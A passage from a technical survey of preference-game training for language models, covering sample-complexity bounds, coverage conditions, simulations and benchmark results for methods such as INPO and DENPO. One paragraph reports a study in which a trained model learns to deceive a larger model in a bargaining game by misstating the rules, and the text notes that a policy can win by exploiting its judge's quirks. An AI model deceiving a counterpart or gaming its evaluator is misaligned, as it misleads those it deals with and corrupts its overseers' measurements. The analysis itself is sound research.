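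Part of the exponential factor is unavoidable for any algorithm, as the earlier example with exp(1/(4β)) responses and a uniform π₀ shows. At β = 0.01, K is about 7 × 10^10, and a dataset of 18 billion comparisons has at most an even chance of containing the hidden response h. If h is missing, the regularised gap stays near one quarter. Yet C is one, and ln|class| is only 25. An eluder coefficient could account for such a class in the online setting, but the offline theorem has no such term, so the exponential factor has to account for it.

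### Faster rates without pessimism

*Beyond Pessimism* (Zhang, Chen and Jiang, 2026) also analyses the plain equilibrium of a fitted game, but uses least squares instead of maximum likelihood. It assumes unilateral coverage and obtains a bound proportional to 1/n with no exponential factor. A simplified version of the argument for a single prompt shows how.

Let π* be the true equilibrium, π̂ the fitted one, and D the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. Let e be the largest error, over all responses, in the fitted win rate against π*. From the formula for the two equilibria,

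KL(π̂ ‖ π*) + KL(π* ‖ π̂) = (1/β) × sum over a of (π̂(a) − π*(a)) (P̂(a beats π̂) − P(a beats π*))

Replacing P̂(a beats π̂) with P̂(a beats π*) does not change the sum, because P̂(a beats b) + P̂(b beats a) = 1 makes the difference cancel. The right-hand side is therefore at most De/β. By Pinsker's inequality the left-hand side is at least D², so

D ≤ e/β

The fitted equilibrium is close to the true one if the fitted win rates against the true one are accurate. Errors on other pairs don't matter, so the learner doesn't need pessimism to guard against them. The fitted win rates against π̂ are then wrong by at most e + D, and the inequality behind logarithmic regret gives

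gap(π̂) ≤ (1 + 1/β)² e² / (2β)

At β = 0.1, this is about 600e², so a gap of 0.05 requires an e of about 0.009. Under unilateral coverage, e² is at most about CL/n, which gives the 1/n rate. Zhang and colleagues prove this rate with a factor of 1/β + 1/β³. Ignoring constants, at β = 0.1 their bound requires fewer comparisons than Ye and colleagues' bound only for gaps below about 0.001.

They also replace the exact equilibrium with self-play on the fitted game. After T rounds, this adds at most 24/(β√(T + 1)) to the duality gap of the last policy. At β = 0.1, this bound falls to 0.1 after about 5.8 million rounds. Each round updates the probability of every response, so the computation still depends on K.

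The exponential factor disappears from the formula because the coverage coefficient C can contain it. For the hidden-response functions with a uniform reference policy, C is about K, so it is exponential in 1/β when K is exp(1/(4β)).

Unilateral coverage is also hard to check, because it depends on an equilibrium that the learner has yet to find. *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) avoids this problem by requiring the data to cover every response against the reference policy, which the developer knows. The paper studies games with any number of players, whose interests need not be opposed. The rate is again 1/n, but for two players the bound contains a factor of exp(2/β), or about 5 × 10^8 at β = 0.1. This factor comes from converting errors against the reference policy into errors against the learned one.

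The table compares the four results for the regularised game, without constants and for small β. C is the coefficient for the coverage named in each row.

| Result | What the data must cover | Comparisons for a gap of ε |
|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | The equilibrium against every opponent | CL/ε² |
| Wu and colleagues | The reference policy against itself | exp(8/β) × CL/(β³ε) |
| Zhang, Chen and Jiang | The equilibrium against every opponent | CL/(β³ε) |
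| Chen and Zhang | Every response against the reference policy | exp(2/β) × CL/(βε) |

Only Wu and colleagues' condition is easy to meet when the K responses are unrelated, because a developer can collect pairs from the reference policy. But their bound has the largest exponential factor. In the other three rows, C is at least of order K if the responses are unrelated and the winner is close to a single response.

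### New data in every round

A developer can also collect a new dataset in each round. *Direct Nash Optimization* (Rosset, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) calls this batched on-policy learning, a compromise between using a single fixed dataset and updating after every few labels. In each round, the method draws responses from the current policy, and optionally from a stronger model. It uses each response's win rate against the current policy as the reward, and fits the next policy to these rewards by a form of regression. The paper proves that the policies converge to the equilibrium on average and can improve in every round. A separate finite-sample theorem bounds the difference between each round's learned policy and its target.

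Coverage is much easier to obtain for one round. One multiplicative-weights update with learning rate λ makes no response more than exp(λ) times as likely. At λ = 1, this factor is about 2.7, so data from the current policy cover the next policy well.

But a small average error in every round doesn't guarantee a small gap at the end. In the hidden-response example, a learner that never samples h leaves h's probability unchanged. If that probability is 10^−50 and h always wins, the learner's error in the first round is less than 10^−50, yet about 230 exact updates with λ = 1 would have raised the probability to one half. To prevent this failure, the samples have to cover the strongest opponent as well as the next policy. Rosset and colleagues allow the data to include responses from a stronger model. These can supply good answers that the current policy rarely gives, but only if the stronger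 model gives them often enough.

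## Simulations, language-model training runs and measured distances

Language models improve after a few rounds of general-preference training on tens of thousands of prompts, which is far too little data for the guarantees to be informative. These results neither confirm nor refute the theorems. Most experiments measure win rates against one or two opponents, whereas the guarantees concern the strongest possible opponent. Only small simulations measure the gap that the guarantees bound.

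### Simulations with a known winner

In a simulation, researchers choose the preference function, so they can calculate the gap of every policy the learner plays. Wu and colleagues used a simulation with six responses to compare greedy sampling with a more exploratory method. Each prompt and each response is a list of five random numbers between 0 and 1, and another 125 random numbers determine the win rates. Greedy sampling pairs each response from the current policy with one from the reference policy. The exploratory method pairs it with the winner of a small tournament among further samples from the current policy.

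Over five repetitions, regret grew at very similar rates under both methods and was slightly higher for greedy sampling. Wu and colleagues relate the difference to the larger constant in their theorem. The comparison is a weak test of exploration because one of the two tournaments had a single entrant, so its winner was another sample from the current policy.

The preferences are also weak. Each win rate combines many random numbers, all positive, so most pairs nearly tie. By a rough calculation, a typical win rate is within about two percentage points of one half. At β = 1, the reference policy's regularised gap is then only about 0.0001, and a learner that kept the reference policy throughout would have a regret of about one after 10,000 rounds.

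Wu and colleagues also tried KL weights β of 1/2 and 1/3, and greedy sampling converged each time. At these weights exp(1/β) is at most about 20, so the simulation doesn't test the range where the exponential factor matters most. The factor at the end of their proof is much larger, 130,000 at β = 1 and about 2 × 10^14 at β = 1/3, so the bound is vacuous for any run of ordinary length.

Lee and colleagues simulated greedy sampling with bilinear preferences, once with 20 responses and five features and once with 40 responses and ten features. The true matrix had rank two. They ran 10,000 rounds with 20 random seeds and varied β from 100 to 0.0001. Regret followed a log T curve at β = 100 and a √T curve at β = 0.001, as their theorem predicts. As β fell, total regret first grew in proportion to 1/β and then levelled off.

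The curves over time are evidence of learning, because a learner that kept the reference policy would have regret proportional to T. The dependence on β is weaker evidence, because a learner that learned nothing would show much the same dependence. The reference policy's regularised gap is at most 1/(8β). It is roughly proportional to 1/β at large β and levels off as β shrinks, since it cannot exceed one half. At β = 100, a learner that kept the reference policy would have regret of at most 12.5 after 10,000 rounds, so there is little regret for learning to remove.

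Even at these sizes, the √T bound is still vacuous when the runs end. With constants set to one and the best possible coverage, the bound drops below T/2 only after 12,500 rounds for five features and 400,000 rounds for ten features.

Neither simulation can show how regret grows with K, because Wu and colleagues used a single value of K, and Lee and colleagues doubled the number of responses and features together. A better test would hold the features and β fixed and raise K from ten to a million. Over that range √K grows by a factor of 316 and ln K by a factor of six, so the two rates would be easy to tell apart. The test would also need deliberately hard preferences, such as a single hidden response that beats all the others, because random preferences are rarely close to the worst case.

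Continuous control is harder because the number of actions, K, is infinite. Swamy and colleagues applied SPO, their self-play method, to such tasks. Ye and colleagues point out that SPO's learner observes the probability that one behaviour beats another, not just which one a labeller picked. This removes label noise, but the learner still has to find good actions among infinitely many.

### Three rounds on a 7-billion-parameter model

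In 2024, Ye and colleagues tested a practical version of their online algorithm on Zephyr-SFT-7B, an open language model trained on example conversations but not on preferences. They used 60,000 training prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset. The preference labels came from a model built on LLaMA3-8B rather than from people, and were treated as correct.

The run had three rounds. In each, Ye and colleagues fitted a new preference model to all the labels collected so far and then trained the policy again from the starting model. They used a self-play form of IPO (identity preference optimisation). The IPO loss pushes the model towards a fixed margin between the log-probabilities of the winning and losing responses, measured relative to the reference policy. For comparison, they trained one model with DPO and another with IPO, both offline on one labelled pair per prompt.

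| Model | Win rate against offline IPO | Win rate on AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.1% | 4.63% |
| Offline DPO | 41% | 9.33% |
| Offline IPO | 50% | 9.36% |
| Online, three rounds | 78% | 17.67% |

(The caption of the published table names offline DPO as the opponent in the first column, but the column heading and the 50% entry show that it is offline IPO.)

The judge in the first column is the same preference model that labelled the training data, so a policy could win by exploiting its quirks. AlpacaEval 2 is a more independent test, in which GPT-4 compares each answer with one of its own. The score there nearly doubled too, so at least part of the improvement carried over to another judge and to new prompts.

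The improvement seems to come mainly from the new data. Offline DPO and offline IPO score almost the same on AlpacaEval 2, although only DPO assumes Bradley-Terry preferences. The online run had more comparisons and better responses to learn from. Without an online run of DPO, these figures can't separate the benefit of new data from the benefit of general preferences.

The run also differs from the algorithm in the theorem.

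| | Theorem | Training run |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring opponent | The policy with the most uncertain outcome | The best of four samples from the main policy |
| Main policy | The exact equilibrium of the fitted game | A network after some training on the self-play loss |
| Number of batches | At least twice the eluder coefficient | 3 |
| Size of a change in the policy | Log-probability of the whole answer | Average log-probability per token |

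With three batches, the theorem applies only if the eluder coefficient is at most 1.5. In a class with a coefficient that small, one or two batches of comparisons would have to reveal nearly everything about people's preferences.

Averaging over tokens changes the meaning of the KL weight. Ye and colleagues adopted it because IPO normally failed to converge without it. For two answers of 100 tokens, the average is a hundredth of the total, so reaching the same margin takes a hundred times as large a change in the log-probability of the whole answers, and a nominal weight of 0.1 acts like a weight of about 0.001. The target margin at 0.1 is five nats per token, or a factor of about 150 for each token. A brief training run presumably stops well short of that, so the trained policy may be far from the equilibrium, even for the fitted preferences.

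### General preferences against rewards

Nan and colleagues compared three online methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already put through preference training. The methods were the reward-based XPO, the self-play method INPO, and DENPO, the practical version of their own exploratory algorithm. Each method ran for three rounds with the same 20,000 UltraFeedback prompts per round. The table gives scores averaged over three training runs. The second AlpacaEval column uses a stronger judge, GPT-4 Turbo instead of GPT-4o mini.

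| Model | AlpacaEval 2 | AlpacaEval 2, stronger judge | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.8% | 28.6% | 6.64 | 36.4% |
| XPO | 47.1% | 40.8% | 6.91 | 45.3% |
| INPO, default step | 53.7% | 45.8% | 6.99 | 50.8% |
| DENPO, default step | 52.0% | 44.3% | 6.93 | 50.7% |
| INPO, eight times the step | 30.2% | 26.8% | 5.38 | 17.7% |
| DENPO, eight times the step | 58.3% | 47.9% | 7.04 | 55.1% |

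INPO at its default setting beats XPO on every benchmark, by five to seven percentage points on the three scored by win rate. The training labels came from Skywork-Reward-V2, a model that gives each response a single score, so the preferences among responses to a prompt could not form a cycle. INPO's lead therefore isn't evidence that human preferences are cyclic. It must have another cause, such as INPO's loss function or settings. Nan and colleagues describe a sweep over step sizes for INPO and DENPO but not for XPO.

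The comparison of DENPO with INPO is also hard to interpret, because the ranking depends on the step size. At the default step size, DENPO scored slightly lower on all four benchmarks. It scored higher only with larger steps, which harmed INPO. At eight times the default step size and a quarter of the KL weight, DENPO reached its best scores, while INPO fell below the untrained model on every benchmark in every run.

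Nan and colleagues credit DENPO's results to both stabilisation and active exploration. DENPO adds to INPO a term that keeps the new policy close to the current one and an adversary that supplies half of the responses. Only the adversary adds exploration. The stabilising term seems to matter at least as much, because INPO becomes much worse than its starting point, whereas a method that merely explored too little would stay near it.

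DENPO also differs from the algorithm in the theorem. It keeps no earlier pairs, estimates each win rate from only four samples, and trains the adversary with a loss similar to DPO's instead of searching for the policy that would best expose a disagreement.

Preference models may have a clearer advantage in predicting choices than in training. Ye and colleagues trained a Bradley-Terry reward model and a general preference model from the same starting model on the same data. On the reasoning questions of RewardBench, the preference model was more accurate, scoring 80.7% against 74.2% with Gemma-2B and 94.8% against 87.8% with LLaMA3-8B. In the other three categories, the two models' accuracies were within two points of each other.

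The general model takes both responses as input together, whereas the reward model scores each one separately. Comparing two solutions side by side can make an error easier to spot, even when a single score for each response would describe the labellers' preferences perfectly. The general model's higher accuracy therefore supports comparing responses directly, but it is not necessarily evidence that the preferences contain cycles.

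### Benchmark win rates and the gap

If an opponent wins a fraction q of comparisons with a policy, the policy's unregularised gap is at least q − 1/2. A high win rate does not give an upper bound on the opponent's own gap, because some untested policy might still beat that opponent nearly every time.

In their first experiments, Ye and colleagues used IPO to train three models offline, each with a different KL weight, and compared them with each other and with the starting model. The model with the smallest weight beat the starting model 88% of the time and the other two models 67% and 77% of the time. Its gap appears to be zero against these three opponents. But the online model beat it 78% of the time, so its true gap is at least 0.28.

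The online model scored 17.67% on AlpacaEval 2, which means that GPT-4's answers won about 82% of the time. By the same reasoning, the model's gap is at least 0.32 on those prompts and with that judge. GPT-4 may favour its own answers, which would inflate this figure. A score can therefore nearly double while the gap stays large.

Of two policies, the one that scores higher against a common opponent can still lose to the other head to head. Zhou and colleagues trained several policies from gemma-2-2b-it and used a fine-tuned model as the true preference function. Magnetic preference optimisation (MPO) had a lower win rate against the reference policy than Nash-MD did, but it consistently beat Nash-MD head to head. A benchmark with the reference policy as the only opponent would have ranked Nash-MD above MPO.

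Zhou and colleagues describe this as non-transitive behaviour of the preference function. However, policies can behave this way even when every response has a hidden score. Suppose three policies choose at random among responses with scores of 2, 4 and 9, of 1, 6 and 8, and of 3, 5 and 7, and the higher score always wins. The first policy beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each in five of the nine possible pairings. The policies therefore form a cycle even though the scores put the responses in a consistent order. The von Neumann winner here always gives the response with a score of 9.

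Training an opponent against the finished policy would be a more informative test. The researcher freezes the policy and trains the opponent with ordinary reinforcement learning, rewarding each response by its win rate against the frozen policy. The opponent's final win rate minus one half is a lower bound on the gap. If the opponent fails to win, that is only weak evidence of a small gap, because training may have missed responses that would have won.

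*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) carries out a search of this kind in a bargaining game by training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model against a frozen GPT-OSS-120B. After about 50 training steps, the smaller model begins to exploit the larger one by misstating the rules that determine how much each player values the items, which leads the larger model to accept worse deals. When the frozen opponent is instead an agent trained with Advantage Alignment, the new agent can't exploit it and learns to cooperate.

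In the bargaining game, unlike in a preference game, the players talk to each other and each can gain without the other losing. Still, the game shows that a short search can expose a weakness in a capable model that ordinary opponents might not reveal. There seems to be no published search of this kind against a language model trained on general preferences. The evaluations by Ye and colleagues and Nan and colleagues use fixed opponents.

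### Distances between language models

Some bounds depend on how far policies move from the data or the reference policy, and researchers can measure these distances. Ye and colleagues used Gemma-7B-it to collect responses to 15,000 prompts for training the smaller Gemma-2B-it. The average KL divergence between the two models was 456.4, so for some responses one model's probability must be at least exp(456.4), or about 10^198, times the other's.

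A coverage coefficient based on such ratios makes any offline bound vacuous, and Ye and colleagues use the measurement to motivate online learning.

The paper's own coefficient compares the errors of preference functions, which can be similar even when the two models almost never give identically worded answers, so the measurement does not show that this coefficient is as large. The two Gemma models also come from separate training runs, so their divergence is weak evidence of how far preference training moves a single model.

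Ye and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Bai and colleagues, in which the average ratio of the trained model's probabilities to the initial model's exceeded exp(25), or about 7 × 10^10, during RLHF. The KL penalty in the preference game limits every such ratio to exp(1/β), so an exact equilibrium could be this far from the initial model only if β were below 0.04. Bai and colleagues trained with rewards, so their penalty isn't directly comparable, but if a general-preference method moves a model as far, greedy sampling's factor of exp(1/β) has to be at least 7 × 10^10.

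The weights in recent training runs are smaller still. For those that Nan and colleagues used, exp(1/β) ranges from about 5 × 10^173 to 10^695. An equilibrium must score at least one half against the reference policy after its own KL penalty is subtracted, so its KL divergence from that policy is at most 1/(2β). This limit is 800 at the smallest of these weights, 0.000625, and 400 at the next smallest, 0.00125. Therefore, only at the smallest weight could an equilibrium be as far from its reference policy as the two Gemma models are from each other.

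Even such small weights exclude many distant opponents from the regularised game. At β = 0.001, an opponent with a KL divergence of 456 from the reference policy incurs a penalty of 0.456, so it would gain nothing against the reference policy even if it won 95% of comparisons. An outside model such as GPT-4 can therefore beat a policy on a benchmark without contributing to that policy's regularised gap.

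*KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) argues that coverage of every policy (global coverage) is an unnecessarily strong requirement, because the KL penalty keeps learned policies near the reference. It therefore considers local coverage, meaning coverage of only the policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference. The local coverage coefficient is never larger than the global one.

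Even when the KL divergence is small, a policy can make some answers enormously more likely than the reference policy does, because the divergence is an average. For example, a policy with a divergence of only 1 can spend 1% of its probability on an answer that the reference policy gives with probability 10^−46, which makes that answer about 10^44 times as likely. A small measured divergence would show that a policy's typical answers are not much more likely than under the reference policy, but it would not rule out a huge increase for rare ones.

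### Why training works without a useful guarantee

A strong starting model accounts for much of the success. If its answers to a prompt vary in quality, the learner can improve by making the better ones more likely. A judge with a consistent ranking prefers the best of four samples to a fifth sample 80% of the time, because each of the five is equally likely to be the best. The best-of-four policy has a KL divergence of at most 0.64 from the starting model. An improvement as large as the 78% win rate over offline IPO therefore doesn't require the learner to find rare responses.

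Before Nan and colleagues trained it, Llama-3-8B-Instruct won 36% of its Arena-Hard comparisons against an early version of GPT-4. For many prompts, eight samples from such a model probably include at least one good answer. The worst-case example in which INPO fails removes this advantage.

This explanation accounts for improvement over the starting model but not for a small gap. If the model almost never gives a winning type of answer, training on its samples would miss that type, and so would a benchmark whose opponents don't give it either.

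Preferences may also depend on only a few features. The bilinear preference models described earlier are some evidence for this, since they did well with small embeddings. But there would have to be very few features for the bounds to be informative. With 60,000 comparisons, one for each prompt in either set of training runs, greedy sampling's √T bound falls below T/2 only for six features or fewer, even with constants set to one and the best possible coverage.

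A low effective dimension could still help in ways that worst-case proofs don't capture. Estimating the eluder coefficient or the coverage coefficient for an actual preference model would give the most direct evidence, but the experiments above report accuracy and win rates instead. Good accuracy on test pairs only shows that the model generalises to similar pairs, and the gap can depend on a pair that the test set doesn't contain.

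Small updates also prevent damage by keeping the network near the responses that the labels cover, where the estimated win rates are most reliable. In theory, a single exact INPO update at the default step size could make an always-winning response exp(133) times more likely relative to an always-losing one. The change in real training is far smaller. Nan and colleagues made one pass over 20,000 prompts per round with a learning rate of 10^−6. INPO's collapse at larger steps is good evidence that keeping updates small matters.

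A policy that has barely moved cannot have reached an equilibrium far from its starting point. The proofs describe what happens after many accurate updates, whereas these training runs make only a few rough ones. Their success is a reason to use the method, and may be enough for a developer who wants a better chat model, but it is not evidence that the trained policy is close to the von Neumann winner.
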